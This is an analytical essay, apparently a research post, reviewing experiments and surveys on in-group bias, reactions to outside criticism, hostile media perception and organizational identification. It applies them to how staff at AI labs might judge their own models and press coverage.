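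People can also judge their own group more harshly, condemning a deviant more severely because he is one of them. Psychologists call this the black sheep effect. It may not be very dependable either, since six later experiments in France and the United States found practically no difference in how people judged deviants from their own group and from another (d = −0.01). Bettache, Hamamura and colleagues (2019) argue in *Monitoring Moral Virtue* that much of the research on leniency is flawed because the immoral act often also harms the other group. If a striker cheats against my team, I may be angry because he cheated or because we lost. Similarly, an Anthropic researcher may condemn a hasty release by OpenAI because it was wrong or because she thinks it endangers her too.

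### Leniency toward leaders

People may excuse a group's leader more readily than its other members. *A Double Standard When Group Members Behave Badly* (Abrams, Randsley de Moura and Travaglino, 2013) reports five experiments with 623 participants in total. In three of them, participants judged soccer or netball players who had broken the rules in an important match. Participants rated their own team's captain more favorably than either an opposing captain who did the same thing or an ordinary player on their own team. The double standard also appeared in a minimal group and in participants' views on how the offender should be punished or rewarded.

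In the fifth experiment, people were lenient only when they believed the leader was serving the group's interests. If this holds generally, employees would excuse a chief executive who broke a safety promise to keep the company competitive, but not one who broke it to enrich himself. A follow-up by one member of the team casts doubt on this condition. Randsley de Moura, in *Bribery, Blackmail, and the Double Standard for Leader Transgression*, found that people judged their own leaders least punitively regardless of whether the offense helped the group or how severe it was. But Abrams, Travaglino and colleagues (2014), in *A step too far*, found that racism by a leader inhibited this leniency.

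These experiments are stronger evidence than the 2007 study of task assignment because the double standard recurred in several settings. But the same small group of researchers ran all of them, and a sports captain is very different from the head of an AI company. Fans also want their team to win and have no professional duty to be impartial.

### Auditors

Auditors have a duty to check whether a company's accounts are accurate, and investors rely on them to object if the company is too optimistic. The company, known as the client, usually wants them to agree with its figures. Regulators worry that auditors become too friendly with a client over the years, and one common remedy is to make them rotate.

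Bauer (2015), in *The Effects of Client Identity Strength and Professional Identity Salience*, argued that auditors may quickly come to identify with a client. In his two experiments, the auditors had no history with the client. Those who identified more strongly with it, because they shared its values, agreed more with its preferred accounting treatment. Making their identity as auditors more prominent removed this effect and also made auditors more skeptical. Bauer suggested this approach as a cheaper alternative to rotating auditors.

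His doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, gives more detail. Experienced auditors made an ambiguous judgment under one of four combinations of weak or strong client identity and ordinary or heightened professional identity. Auditors agreed with the client less when they had the profession in mind at that moment, but not when they simply identified more strongly with the profession beforehand. In a second experiment, in which the evidence was unambiguous, Bauer could not tell whether a strong client identity made any difference. This inconclusive result doesn't show that clear evidence protects people from bias, though that would be a reasonable guess.

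Bauer's experiment is the closest experimental match to a safety researcher assessing her employer's model, and much closer than the experiments in which schoolboys divided points. If the model deceives its users in 3 of 200 test runs, the researcher has to decide whether it has a dangerous tendency or the test was badly designed, and the evidence may support either conclusion. The company would prefer the second because it could then release the model on time. Like an auditor, she has relevant training and is supposed to be skeptical, and like Bauer's participants, she may share the values of the organization she is judging.

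In Bauer's thesis, auditors' attachment to their profession wasn't enough to make them stricter. This is relevant to the common reassurance that a lab full of people who care about safety will judge its models strictly. If safety researchers are like these auditors, their concern for safety may do little to make them stricter unless something reminds them of it when they evaluate a model. But many safety researchers think about safety all day, so they may differ from the auditors.

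Auditors also have formal standards to apply, and they work for a different firm from the one they check. A safety researcher works for the company whose model she tests, and may own shares in it. Her professional identity may also be harder to separate from her employer, since at a lab that describes its mission as safety, being a good safety researcher and being a loyal employee can feel like the same thing. This suggests that reminding her of her profession would help less than it helped the auditors.

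Christopher Koch and Steven Salterio studied client pressure in a quasi-experiment with highly experienced auditors. The Smith School of Business at Queen's University describes two versions of the task. In one, the client's managers asked the auditor to consider the accounts in light of merger talks. In the other, they told the auditor to waive any further corrections and linked the auditor's future work to the merger's success. Newswise reports that auditors under the more explicit pressure proposed smaller corrections, as did those with more affinity for managing client relationships. But auditors who felt that the pressure compromised their image of themselves as independent professionals proposed larger ones. An AI lab's safety team might similarly resist a manager who pressed it too hard.

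All these auditors gave their judgments on paper. *Linking skeptical judgment with skeptical action* points out that an auditor's doubts are useful only if she acts on them, which means confronting a client who may be annoyed. A safety researcher could likewise assess a model without bias and still not ask her managers to delay it.

### Size and duration in a real career

None of these studies followed anyone for years. The effect could be much larger in a researcher whose attachment to Google DeepMind has deepened over five years. It could also be smaller, because she has seen a lot of evidence about the company, while a boy in the Klee group had no evidence about his group.

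People who favor a meaningless group may not be the same people who favor their real groups. In *PSA008*, the Psychological Science Accelerator planned a large international study to test this by comparing favoritism in minimal groups with favoritism toward a first cousin and toward a compatriot. If favoritism in minimal groups turned out to be unrelated to favoritism in real ones, we could infer little about employees from Tajfel's experiments.

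A bias as small as the one in the cooperation experiments could still matter if colleagues shared it. Suppose, for illustration, that each of 25 reviewers would have a 55 percent chance of calling a model unsafe if they had no stake in it. If they judge independently, a majority will call it unsafe about 69 percent of the time. If every reviewer's judgment then shifts by 0.32 standard deviations in the company's favor, each one's chance of calling the model unsafe falls to about 42 percent, and the chance that a majority will falls to about 22 percent. Adding more reviewers from the same company would lower the majority's chance further, because a larger group cancels out more of the random errors but none of the shared bias.

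## Experiments on how members hear criticism and news coverage

Reviewers from outside a company don't share its staff's bias and could correct for it, but only if the staff take them seriously. Experiments suggest two reasons they might not. People react worse to criticism of their group when it comes from an outsider, which psychologists call the intergroup sensitivity effect. People who care strongly about a dispute also tend to think neutral news reports are slanted against their side, which is called the hostile media effect.

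### The same criticism from a member and from an outsider

In *It's OK if we say it, but you can't*, Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) had Australians read a script in which someone made positive or negative comments about Australia. Some readers were told that the speaker was Australian, others that the speaker was foreign. They took criticism from a fellow Australian surprisingly well but became defensive when it came from a foreigner. University students reacted the same way to comments about students. A further experiment suggested that this was because people considered criticism from their own side more legitimate and more constructive. The source of praise makes no difference, according to *Rules of engagement*, a later article on public debate.

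*Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside* (Hornsey and Imani, 2004) tested whether Australians reacted defensively to foreign critics because they assumed foreigners knew less about Australia. In two experiments, the foreign critic's experience of the country made no difference. Hornsey said in the University of Queensland's *Its ok if we say it no one else can* (2004) that foreigners who had lived and worked in Australia for several years met just as much defensiveness as those who had never been there. A third experiment found that inexperience could count against an Australian critic. Readers' beliefs about whether the critic meant to be constructive predicted their reactions.

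If AI researchers react like this, a lab's engineers would be no more patient with an evaluator who has spent six months testing its models than with a columnist who has never used them. That may be too pessimistic for a technical workplace, where people often defer to whoever knows a system best. But AI lab staff have more reason to suspect a critic's motives than Australians do, because an OpenAI employee may gain if customers stop trusting Anthropic, while a foreigner gains little by insulting Australia.

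Suspicion of motives also appears in other groups. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups* (2023) reports two studies in the United States in which perceived constructiveness again accounted for the effect statistically. How people felt about the other racial group did not change the size of the effect. However, this sort of analysis can't show whether the judgment of motives came before the annoyance. A reader annoyed by a comment may decide afterwards that its author meant harm.

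### What people give up to answer a critic

People can rate a critic badly without giving anything up, so Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre (2019), in *Motivated Collective Defensiveness*, tested whether people would sacrifice anything to defend their group. They showed 118 University of Wyoming students a comment complaining that the university's students lacked culture and diversity. Half believed a fellow student had written it, and half believed it came from a student at Colorado State, a nearby rival. Everyone had five minutes to write a reply and then solve as many anagrams as possible.

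On average, students who thought they were answering the rival wrote for 129 seconds and solved 3.7 anagrams, while those answering a fellow student wrote for 90 seconds and solved 5.2. About 21 percent of the first group criticized the commenter personally, compared with 3 percent of the second. But both groups agreed with the comment to about the same degree.

German students agreed less with a comment calling Europeans old-fashioned and arrogant when they thought an American had written it. They also spent longer replying instead of watching a funny cartoon, though the difference was smaller than in Wyoming. In a third experiment, each solved anagram earned a ticket for a $30 prize draw, and the source of the comment no longer clearly affected how long people wrote. Similarly, an engineer with a deadline might ignore an insult to her company that she would spend an hour rebutting if she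 had time.

### Bystanders object as well

If people reject outside criticism to protect their own group, they shouldn't mind when an outsider criticizes someone else's group. In *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, Thürmer and McCrea (2021) expected only members who identified strongly with a group to make a sacrifice to defend it. Instead, the intergroup sensitivity effect was even larger among uninvolved bystanders. They concluded that people may be enforcing a general norm against criticizing other groups, and judged that most of the classic studies had too few participants.

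Thürmer, McCrea and Beck (2025), in *Message source effects on rejection and costly punishment of criticism across cultures*, repeated the test with 2,207 people in Canada, China and Japan. Each person read four short comments, two describing people from the reader's own country as difficult to work with and two saying the same about people from another country. In each pair, one critic came from the criticized country and one did not. Readers then decided how many of 12 lottery tickets the critic deserved. They received 5 tickets plus half the number they awarded, so readers who gave the critic nothing got 5 tickets instead of a possible 11.

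People in all three places rated a comment about their own country as less constructive when it came from a foreigner (d = 0.32), and they gave the foreigner fewer tickets (d = 0.20). Both effect sizes compare each person's two responses. If the differences follow a bell curve, about 63 percent of people would rate the foreigner's comment as less constructive.

Bystanders in Canada and Japan reacted the same way, often more strongly. Chinese bystanders did not punish the foreign critic or get angrier with him, which is closer to what social identity theory predicts. National identification did not significantly change the size of the effect in the sample as a whole. However, answers to the four questions measuring it were rather inconsistent with one another, which makes any real influence harder to detect. In exploratory results from the third anagram experiment, by contrast, the effect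 on performance was clearer among students who identified more with their university. *Data from Message Source Effects on Rejection and Costly Punishment of Criticism* (Thürmer and McCrea, 2025) documents the data from the three countries for others to reanalyze.

The effect looks fairly dependable. In a conference summary, Thürmer and McCrea report ten experiments with 1,443 participants, followed by two large preregistered studies that confirmed the effect. Participants did not punish outsiders for neutral comments, so they weren't simply penalizing foreigners. But much of this work comes from one small team. FORRT's entry on their earlier study, *Beyond motivated reasoning*, lists one successful replication, which the same two researchers ran.

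The bystander result makes defensiveness at AI labs harder to interpret. Suppose a Google DeepMind researcher is irritated when someone at Meta criticizes Google DeepMind. She might identify with her company, or she might think people shouldn't criticize companies other than their own. If she is just as irritated when the same person criticizes OpenAI, identification is a poor explanation.

### When criticism from a member hurts more

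Group members don't always take criticism better from an insider than from an outsider. Thürmer, McCrea and McIntyre cite three studies in which this tendency, called the intergroup sensitivity effect, disappeared or reversed because a member's criticism seriously threatened the group. An employee who tells a newspaper that her lab skipped a safety test could pose such a threat, because readers may believe her more readily than they would believe a competitor.

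People also react differently to criticism of themselves than to criticism of their group. *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism* describes an earlier experiment in which people reacted more emotionally and defensively to a negative evaluation of themselves from their own group than from another, apparently because they cared more about what their own group thought of them. A safety researcher might therefore be more upset when a colleague calls her work sloppy than when a stranger does, yet defend the lab more strongly against a stranger's criticism than a colleague's.

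### One set of broadcasts, two complaints of bias

In September 1982, after Israeli forces moved into West Beirut, Lebanese militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. American television covered the question of Israel's responsibility at length. In *The Hostile Media Phenomenon*, Vallone, Ross and Lepper (1985) showed 144 Stanford students six segments of this coverage from three networks, 36 minutes in total. Sixty-eight of the students described themselves as pro-Israeli, 27 as pro-Arab and 49 as neutral or mixed. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22 percent of the responsibility, while the pro-Arab students assigned it 57 percent.

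They all saw the same broadcasts and gave these answers:

| | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall slant (1 = against Israel, 5 = fair, 9 = for Israel) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would turn against Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

The two partisan groups can't both be right about the overall slant. In the table, the neutral students gave similar answers to the pro-Israeli students, but Vallone and colleagues advised against concluding that the pro-Israeli students were right. American opinion had generally favored Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realizing it. Also, only the less knowledgeable neutral students agreed with the pro-Israeli group, while the better-informed ones gave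 answers about halfway between the two sides. The researchers left it to others to analyze whether the broadcasts were fair.

Researchers at first had trouble showing that partisans see news coverage as biased against their own side. Three days before the 1980 presidential election, they telephoned 160 voters, and 66 percent said the media had been fair. Among those who saw bias, 89 percent thought it was against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked Carter and Reagan supporters to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Most of those participants no longer felt strongly about the campaign.

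Du, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Attention and Hostile Media Perception in TikTok War News*, report that Hansen and Kim's 2011 meta-analysis of 34 studies found a moderate hostile media effect that grew with people's involvement in the issue. They also cite evidence that people who identify more strongly with their group see more hostility in balanced coverage. This suggests that identification plays a larger role in reactions to news coverage than it did in the large studies of outside criticism.

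### Three ways to find hostility in a fair article

Suppose a newspaper publishes a ten-paragraph article about xAI, with four of praise, four of criticism and two of neutral background. An xAI engineer who thinks the article is hostile could have gone wrong in several ways. She may remember the four critical paragraphs and forget most of the praise, which researchers call selective recall. She may remember everything but count the neutral background as criticism (selective categorization). Or she may agree that the article is evenly divided but still consider it unfair, because she thinks the criticisms are so weak that a fair reporter would have given them one paragraph (differing standards).

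Vallone and colleagues found evidence for differing standards. The two sides still disagreed about fairness after the researchers statistically controlled for what partisans thought the broadcasts contained. The sides also disagreed about the content (see the percentages in the table), but differences in either recall or categorization could explain this. The researchers doubted that the sides were only labeling the same content differently, because each side expected neutral viewers to turn against it. Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) considered the effect well documented but its mechanisms poorly understood. Du and colleagues report that researchers still invoke all three explanations.

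The xAI engineer's mistake would be fairly easy to identify. Asking her to list the article's points from memory would reveal any selective recall. If she labeled each paragraph favorable, neutral or unfavorable with the text in front of her, any odd labels would point to how she categorizes the content rather than to her memory. If her labels matched everyone else's, she could be asked how much space each point deserved.

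People can judge news coverage by different standards without being biased. If one side of a dispute has much better evidence, an article that treats both sides equally misleads its readers. Most scientists would say that a biologist who complains about a "balanced" article on evolution is applying the right standard.

### The same text as a news article and a student essay

Engineers and activists may notice faults in an article that other readers miss. If that explained all their complaints, they would find the same faults wherever the text appeared. *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect* (Gunther and Schmitt, 2004) tested this with a deliberately neutral text about genetically modified food. According to the UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences, neutral readers found the article fair and balanced. Biotechnology researchers who favored modified food thought the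 article was biased against it, and members of a food cooperative who opposed modified food thought the article was biased in favor of it.

The experimenters presented the text to some of these partisans as a news item and to others as an undergraduate's research paper. *The hostile media effect and imagination of audience*, a blog post that quotes a scholarly account of the experiment, reports that partisans made extreme and contradictory judgments of bias about the news version but not about the student version. The words were identical, so the difference must have come from what readers believed about the text's source and audience.

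They may have worried that a news article would influence the public, whereas hardly anyone reads a student's paper. *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, a 2021 review of this research, concludes that the effect is strongest when the issue is divisive, the reader is highly involved, and the audience seems large and vulnerable. But readers may also expect more of a professional reporter than of a student, so someone who thinks a newspaper should have known better isn't necessarily mistaken.

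An outlet's politics also affect whether people see its news as biased. Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022), in *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, ran two preregistered experiments with 817 and 819 participants on American news about the police and COVID-19 rules. Partisans considered neutral reports biased when they came from an outlet on the other side, even after the researchers controlled for participants' prior beliefs about the outlet and the subject. The outlet's politics had little influence on whether participants were willing to share the report. Lab employees could similarly think a newspaper is unfair to them and still share its article with colleagues.

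In the 2026 study by Du and colleagues, 62 Korean and 62 Chinese students at a Korean university watched two TikTok news clips about the war in Ukraine, one from a Korean broadcaster and one from a Chinese newspaper, while a device tracked their eyes. Both groups began by seeing the Korean outlet as more hostile, which counts against any simple theory that people trust their own nation's media. During the session the Korean students came to see both outlets as more hostile, while the Chinese students changed little. Koreans who looked longer at the people in the Chinese clip saw its publisher as less hostile afterwards. But everyone watched the clips in the same order, and the students rated the outlets in general rather than the clips, so the study can't show that where people looked changed what they thought.

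### Coverage of AI companies

News about AI companies meets most of the conditions for a strong hostile media effect. The subject is divisive, the staff are deeply involved, and some of them believe that public opinion could affect whether humanity survives. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are therefore likely to see more bias against their companies in news articles than uninvolved readers do. Activists who want the labs to stop are likely to see bias in the companies' favor.

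A brief search found no study that measured this at any frontier lab, and no collection of staff reactions to press reports that would allow a comparison between labs. Public remarks by individual employees are a poor substitute because the people who make them are unusually willing to speak and know their managers may be reading. Readers who think an article was fair also rarely say so, as Vallone and colleagues pointed out about news audiences in general.

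In the clearest recent example, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly answered Jacob Coxon when he resigned from Anthropic, and conceded that much of his alarm about AI was warranted. It is unclear whether they listened because he had been a colleague, as the intergroup sensitivity effect would predict, or because they already agreed with him. If they already agreed, a journalist making the same argument might have received the same answer.

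### Separating real errors from imagined ones

Lab employees often know things that reporters don't. If a newspaper says that Anthropic released a model without testing it for a certain danger, an engineer who ran that test is right to object. Vallone and colleagues found that students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable saw more bias against their side, and noted that these students had more facts to compare the broadcasts with. But both pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students showed this pattern, so knowledge didn't bring the two sides together. The more knowledgeable students were also more emotionally involved, which makes the effects of knowledge and emotional involvement hard to separate.

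Inside knowledge can also make people worse listeners. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, warned Henry Kissinger that officials with access to secret information eventually stop learning from anyone who lacks it, because they keep wondering what that person would say if he knew what they know. Ellsberg added that they take years to notice how often the secret information is wrong.

Researchers could test for both knowledge and bias by using statements whose truth has since become clear from court records or other documents. Imagine 40 statements about Google DeepMind from news reports, 20 of them flattering and 20 unflattering, with half of each kind false. Employees would mark the ones they believed were false. Three of them might produce these invented results, each out of ten:

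| Statements marked false | Unflattering, false | Unflattering, true | Flattering, false | Flattering, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and fair | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Ignorant and biased | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Knowledgeable and biased | 9 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

The first two employees would look equally knowledgeable if the company counted only the unflattering errors they caught, but their other answers show a difference. The knowledge score is the number of false statements a person marked false minus the number of true statements she marked false. The three employees score 14, 2 and 11 out of a possible 20. The bias score is the number of unflattering statements she marked false minus the number of flattering ones, which gives 0, 12 and 7. The third employee is both well informed and biased, so outsiders should take her corrections seriously but remember that she overlooks errors in her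 employer's favor.

The same employees should also judge statements about OpenAI. Someone who distrusts all negative news would score high on bias for both companies, while someone who favors her own employer would score high only for Google DeepMind. Participants would need anonymity. They should also be able to explain each answer, because an insider may know that one of the documents is wrong.

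This test would miss articles that mislead by emphasis, such as by putting a rare failure in the headline and thousands of successful trials in the last paragraph. To check a complaint about emphasis, researchers could take two groups of people who know little about AI and give one the article and the other the full documents behind it. If the article left its readers with a lower opinion of the lab than the documents did, that would support the staff who called it unfair.

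## Employee surveys of identification, prestige and misconduct

Surveys of organizational identification often ask employees how they react when someone criticizes their employer. One of the most widely used questionnaires comes from Fred Mael and Blake Ashforth, who surveyed 297 alumni of a religious men's college for *Alumni and their alma mater* (1992). People who agree more strongly with its six statements get a higher identification score.

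In *Psychometric Evaluation of the Identification with the Country Scale*, Landabur, Escobar-Campusano and colleagues (2026) reworded the statements to refer to Chile and gave them to 523 Chileans, mostly students. The table paraphrases the statements for a company, but the numbers come from the Chilean survey. They show how closely each answer correlated with the answer about insults.

| Statement | Correlation with the insult statement |
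|---|---|
| Criticism of the company feels like an insult to me | – |
| I care a lot about what outsiders think of the company | 0.50 |
| I usually call the company "we" instead of "they" | 0.45 |
| When the company succeeds, I succeed | 0.60 |
| Praise for the company feels like a compliment to me | 0.68 |
| A critical news story about the company would embarrass me | 0.49 |

Two of the six statements concern criticism, and two more concern praise or outsiders' opinions in general. Someone who takes criticism of her employer personally scores higher for that reason alone, so reporting that high scorers take offense easily is partly circular.

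The Chilean correlations allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If all six statements count equally, the insult statement has a correlation of about 0.80 with the total score. Its correlation with the two statements that don't mention outsiders (saying "we" and sharing in successes) is about 0.59, partly because two statements measure identification less precisely than six. People who feel at one with a group seem to take criticism of it personally, but the full questionnaire exaggerates the connection.

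Researchers often shorten the questionnaire, which can make the problem worse. *Environmental Corporate Social Responsibility and Workplace Pro-Environmental Behaviors* used only four of the statements, including both about criticism.

None of the statements is about whether the criticism is wrong. An Anthropic employee could feel insulted by an article and still admit that it was accurate, and if it embarrassed her, she may well have believed it. A finding that people with high scores reject accurate criticism more often would therefore not be circular.

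A simpler measure, which doesn't mention criticism, uses seven pairs of circles that overlap to different degrees. One circle stands for the employee and the other for the organization, and employees choose the pair that best matches how much they overlap with the organization. Lauzier and Durand (2026), in *Examination of the reliability and validity of a French adaptation*, compared a French version with the six statements in three samples and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.65. People who chose a pair twice, a month apart, gave similar answers (r = 0.82). The correlations are too low to treat the two measures as interchangeable, but a survey of lab employees could use the circles to measure identification and ask about criticism separately.

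### Perceived external prestige

Mael and Ashforth found that alumni identified more with their college if they considered it prestigious and distinctive, and less if they saw a lot of competition within it. Competition with other colleges was unrelated to how strongly they identified. If AI labs are similar, racing against other labs won't by itself make employees more attached to their own, but fighting with other teams over computing power might make them less attached. Unlike alumni, though, employees who own shares in their lab may have a lot to lose if a competitor does better.

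Perceived external prestige is how highly employees believe outsiders regard their organization. Smidts, van Riel and Pruyn (2000), in *The Impact of Employee Communication and Perceived External Prestige on Organizational Identification*, explained why perceived prestige might strengthen identification. Employees learn what outsiders think from the press, from people they know and from the company itself. If they believe outsiders admire the company, they feel proud to belong to it and think better of themselves, which gives them a reason to make the company a larger part of who they are.

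Smidts and his colleagues tested this with survey answers from 388 employees of a large customer service organization. Employees who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived prestige scored about 0.42 standard deviations higher on identification, after the researchers controlled for communication inside the organization. Communication climate, the extent to which employees felt that people were open with them, took them seriously and gave them a say, had a larger coefficient, 0.52. A lab that listens to dissenters may therefore end up with more loyal staff than one that only has a good reputation. Those staff would also have good reason to think well of the lab, because it listens to them.

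The survey measured everything at the same time, so identification might have raised perceived prestige rather than the reverse. An employee attached to her company may remember the compliments she hears about it and assume most outsiders agree with them. Smidts and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and recommended studies that follow employees over time.

The reverse explanation deserves particular attention here because all 388 people worked for the same organization. They disagreed about its prestige even though it had broadly one reputation. Some may have met more satisfied customers than others, but some must have judged its reputation less accurately. A published version of the research under the same title, by Smidts, Pruyn and van Riel (2001), covered three organizations. The relative importance of prestige and communication differed between them, which the researchers attributed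 to differences in the companies' reputations.

Studies of change give better evidence that prestige affects identification. Weisman and colleagues describe one in which newcomers' identification changed along with their perceptions of the organization's prestige. They also cite research suggesting that employees may identify less after their company merges with one that has a poorer image. A merger changes the company's standing for everyone at once, so employees' prior attachment can't fully explain such a drop. But mergers also bring new managers and layoffs, which could themselves weaken identification.

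Researchers could check for overestimation by asking outsiders what they think of a lab. Suppose 45 percent of AI researchers at universities consider the lab careful, but employees who identify weakly with it guess that 50 percent do, and those who identify strongly guess 65 percent. Both groups are guessing the same number, so the lab's real reputation can't explain the 15-point difference. If the researchers had also asked these employees on their first day, they could see whether the high guesses came before or after the strong identification.

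### Prestige at AI labs

No published survey appears to have asked frontier lab staff how they think outsiders regard their employer. Public opinion polls can't substitute for such a survey, because they measure outsiders' views rather than employees' perceptions of those views.

A lab can also have a different reputation with each audience. Investors may admire it for its revenue while safety researchers at universities distrust it for releasing models too fast. Smidts and his colleagues expected prestige to matter most when it came from outsiders whom employees considered important. Carmeli, Gilat and Weisberg took a stakeholder approach to prestige in *Perceived External Prestige, Organizational Identification and Affective Commitment*.

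Suppose employees believe that investors would rate their lab 9 out of 10, engineers looking for jobs would rate it 7, and outside safety researchers would rate it 3. A product engineer who gives these opinions weights of 50, 40 and 10 percent gets an average of 7.6. One of the lab's own safety researchers, who gives them weights of 10, 20 and 70 percent, gets 4.4. If prestige strengthens identification, the engineer should identify with the lab more than the safety researcher does, even though they agree about what each group thinks.

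The safety researcher could raise her average without any change in the lab's reputation. If she decided that outside safety researchers don't understand how the lab works, gave their opinion only 20 percent of the weight, and split the rest equally between the other two audiences, her average would rise to 7.0. Tajfel and Turner expected members of a poorly rated group to change the terms of comparison in much this way. She might be right that outsiders misunderstand the lab, but her reason would be more suspect if she had valued their opinion until they criticized the lab.

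SignalFire found that engineers were far more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. This suggests that Anthropic had higher standing with recruits, although pay might also explain the difference. If Anthropic did have higher standing, prestige theory would predict that its staff identify more strongly with their lab than OpenAI's staff do, provided they know about this advantage and care about it.

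A reputation for responsibility may matter more to most employees than commercial success. In one study that Weisman and colleagues review, employees identified more with companies they considered socially responsible and good at developing people and products, but perceived market and financial performance made no significant difference. Another study found that chief executives identified more with their company when it performed well financially. If both results hold at AI labs, a rise in a lab's valuation would lead its chief executive to identify more strongly with the lab than it would its safety researchers. The researchers would respond more to praise for the lab's conduct.

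Smidts and his colleagues suggested that prestige would matter more in companies with famous brands, and that information from the company would matter more in young, fast-growing ones with many newcomers. Frontier labs fit both descriptions. Weisman and colleagues cite a study of managers in banking, telecommunications, and research and development that found the link between prestige and identification weakened after ten years with the employer. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so nobody has worked there that long.

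When outsiders praise a lab for its safety, its employees may become more attached to it and therefore less critical of it. The lab could then find it harder to keep the standards that earned the praise. Some evidence supports each step, but researchers would need to follow the same employees through the whole process to show that it happens.

### Benefits and harms at work

Riketta (2005) and Lee, Park and Koo (2015) conducted meta-analyses of surveys of identification. *Where there is light, there is dark* (Conroy, Henle and colleagues, 2017) reports the averages from the 2015 analysis. On average, identification correlated at 0.41 with desirable attitudes, such as job satisfaction, and at 0.29 with desirable behavior, such as helping beyond one's formal duties.

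These associations are moderate. If the scores follow bell curves, about 63 percent of employees with above-median identification would also have above-median attitudes, compared with 50 percent if the two were unrelated. For behavior, the figure would be about 59 percent. Many employees who feel little attachment to their company still work hard for it.

People who identify strongly with their organization are also less inclined to quit. On a safety team, such a researcher might stay long enough to learn how the lab's models fail, or repeat a suspicious test on a Saturday. These would be benefits even if she also thought too highly of the lab.

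However, employees can score better on some measures of good behavior by staying silent. Weisman and colleagues report that strongly identified employees engage in less counterproductive behavior, a category that usually includes working slowly on purpose. The measure in *Does a Good Company Reduce the Unhealthy Behavior of Its Members?* also counted telling outsiders that the company was a terrible place to work. By that standard, an OpenAI employee who publicly warned that the company was neglecting safety might score worse than one who kept quiet.

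Conroy and colleagues found evidence linking strong identification to unethical behavior, resistance to change, poorer performance, conflict with coworkers, negative emotions and reduced well-being. These harms depend partly on circumstances, such as threats to the organization's identity, and on the employee's morals and other attachments.

An overidentified employee relies almost entirely on membership in the organization to meet their needs. Dukerich, Kramer and Parks warned in 1998 that such people may suppress their own disagreement, support unethical conduct and work too much. A researcher whose friends, housemates and sense of purpose all come from one lab would be at risk, because objecting to the lab's plans could endanger all three.

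Smidts and his colleagues advised managers that strong identification could help counter unjustified bad publicity because it makes staff favor the organization. But the same bias would also help counter justified bad publicity, unless employees can reliably tell which criticism is justified.

### Unethical behavior for the company's benefit

In 2015 the public learned that Volkswagen's engineers had built a device that made the company's cars look cleaner in emissions tests than they were. Management researchers call this unethical pro-organizational behavior, meaning conduct that breaks ethical standards to help one's organization. At an AI lab, an employee might leave an alarming test result out of a public safety report so that a model could launch on time.

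Identification could encourage employees to lie for their company in several ways. An employee gains more from a successful lie if the company's success feels like her own. She may see the lie as self-defense if a threat to the company feels like a threat to her. She may also consider it loyal, and therefore not really wrong.

Elizabeth Umphress, John Bingham and Marie Mitchell tested the connection between identification and misconduct in two field studies published in 2010. Strongly identified employees were more likely to behave unethically for their company when they also believed strongly in returning favors. Because the result depended on both, it doesn't show that identification alone is enough. The result fits Yamagishi's reciprocity theory fairly well, because employees who believe in returning favors may expect the company to reward their loyalty, or feel that they owe it something.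 Later researchers often cite these studies for the simpler claim that identification leads to misconduct.

Irshad and Bashir (2020), in *The Dark Side of Organizational Identification*, proposed a different route from identification to misconduct, through extra work that employees do because the company expects it. They surveyed 356 people at universities, banks and telecommunications companies, and 259 in the hospitality industry. In the hospitality survey, employees who identified more with their organization did more of this work, and those who did more of it were more willing to break rules or act unethically for the organization's sake. The pattern was stronger among employees who had a close relationship with their manager. In both surveys, this work was also linked to a feeling of deserving special treatment.

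If this applies to AI labs, a company that expects everyone to make sacrifices for its mission could cause misconduct that no manager asked for. An engineer who has given up her weekends to meet a launch date may find it easier to skip a safety check. The surveys don't show that such sacrifices cause misconduct, though, and people who are willing to bend rules for an employer may simply be more willing to work weekends.

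Whether employees who identify strongly with their organization cheat may depend on whom the cheating helps. *Re-examine the influence of organizational identification on unethical pro-supervisor behavior* (Sun, Shi and Wang, 2022) reports a survey of 578 Chinese employees, conducted in three rounds two weeks apart. It asked whether employees had done things like hiding a supervisor's mistakes from the organization or exaggerating the supervisor's performance. Employees who identified more with the organization did slightly less of this (r = −0.14), apparently because they felt obliged to protect it. An earlier study, which treated such behavior as indirectly helping the organization, had found the opposite.

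An employee who identifies strongly with Google DeepMind might therefore report a manager who hid a failed safety test from the company's leaders, yet help those leaders hide the same failure from the public. Staff's willingness to report problems internally is little evidence that they are honest with outsiders, but a lab could easily conclude from it that their loyalty makes the lab more honest.

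Two meta-analyses published in 2026 cover related questions, but neither combined studies that treat identification as a cause of misconduct. *Unethical pro-organizational behavior and actors' work attitudes, behaviors, and performance* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers 55 studies with 18,074 participants. People who did more unethical things for their organization also tended to voluntarily help it more (r = 0.23) and to behave more deviantly at work (r = 0.23). The researchers found no clear association between this unethical behavior and job performance. The link with deviance may be partly circular, because their category of deviant behavior included deceiving customers, which employees sometimes do to benefit the company.

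In *The Effect of Unethical Leadership on Employees' Unethical Pro-Organizational Behaviour*, Harun and Taib (2026) found a moderate association between unethical leadership and employee misconduct meant to benefit the organization. They combined 20 results from 12 studies, with 6,892 participants, but saw some signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. If leaders influence their staff in this way, a lab's employees may learn more about acceptable conduct from how its executives treat regulators than from its written principles. Employees who identify strongly with the lab might be especially ready to follow that example, but this analysis can't show whether they are.

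### What these surveys can and can't show

Most of these studies rely on employees' descriptions of themselves. Someone in a good mood may rate her employer's prestige, her attachment to the employer and her own conduct more favorably. Some people also tend to agree with questionnaire statements regardless of their content. Researchers call the resulting overlap between answers shared method variance.

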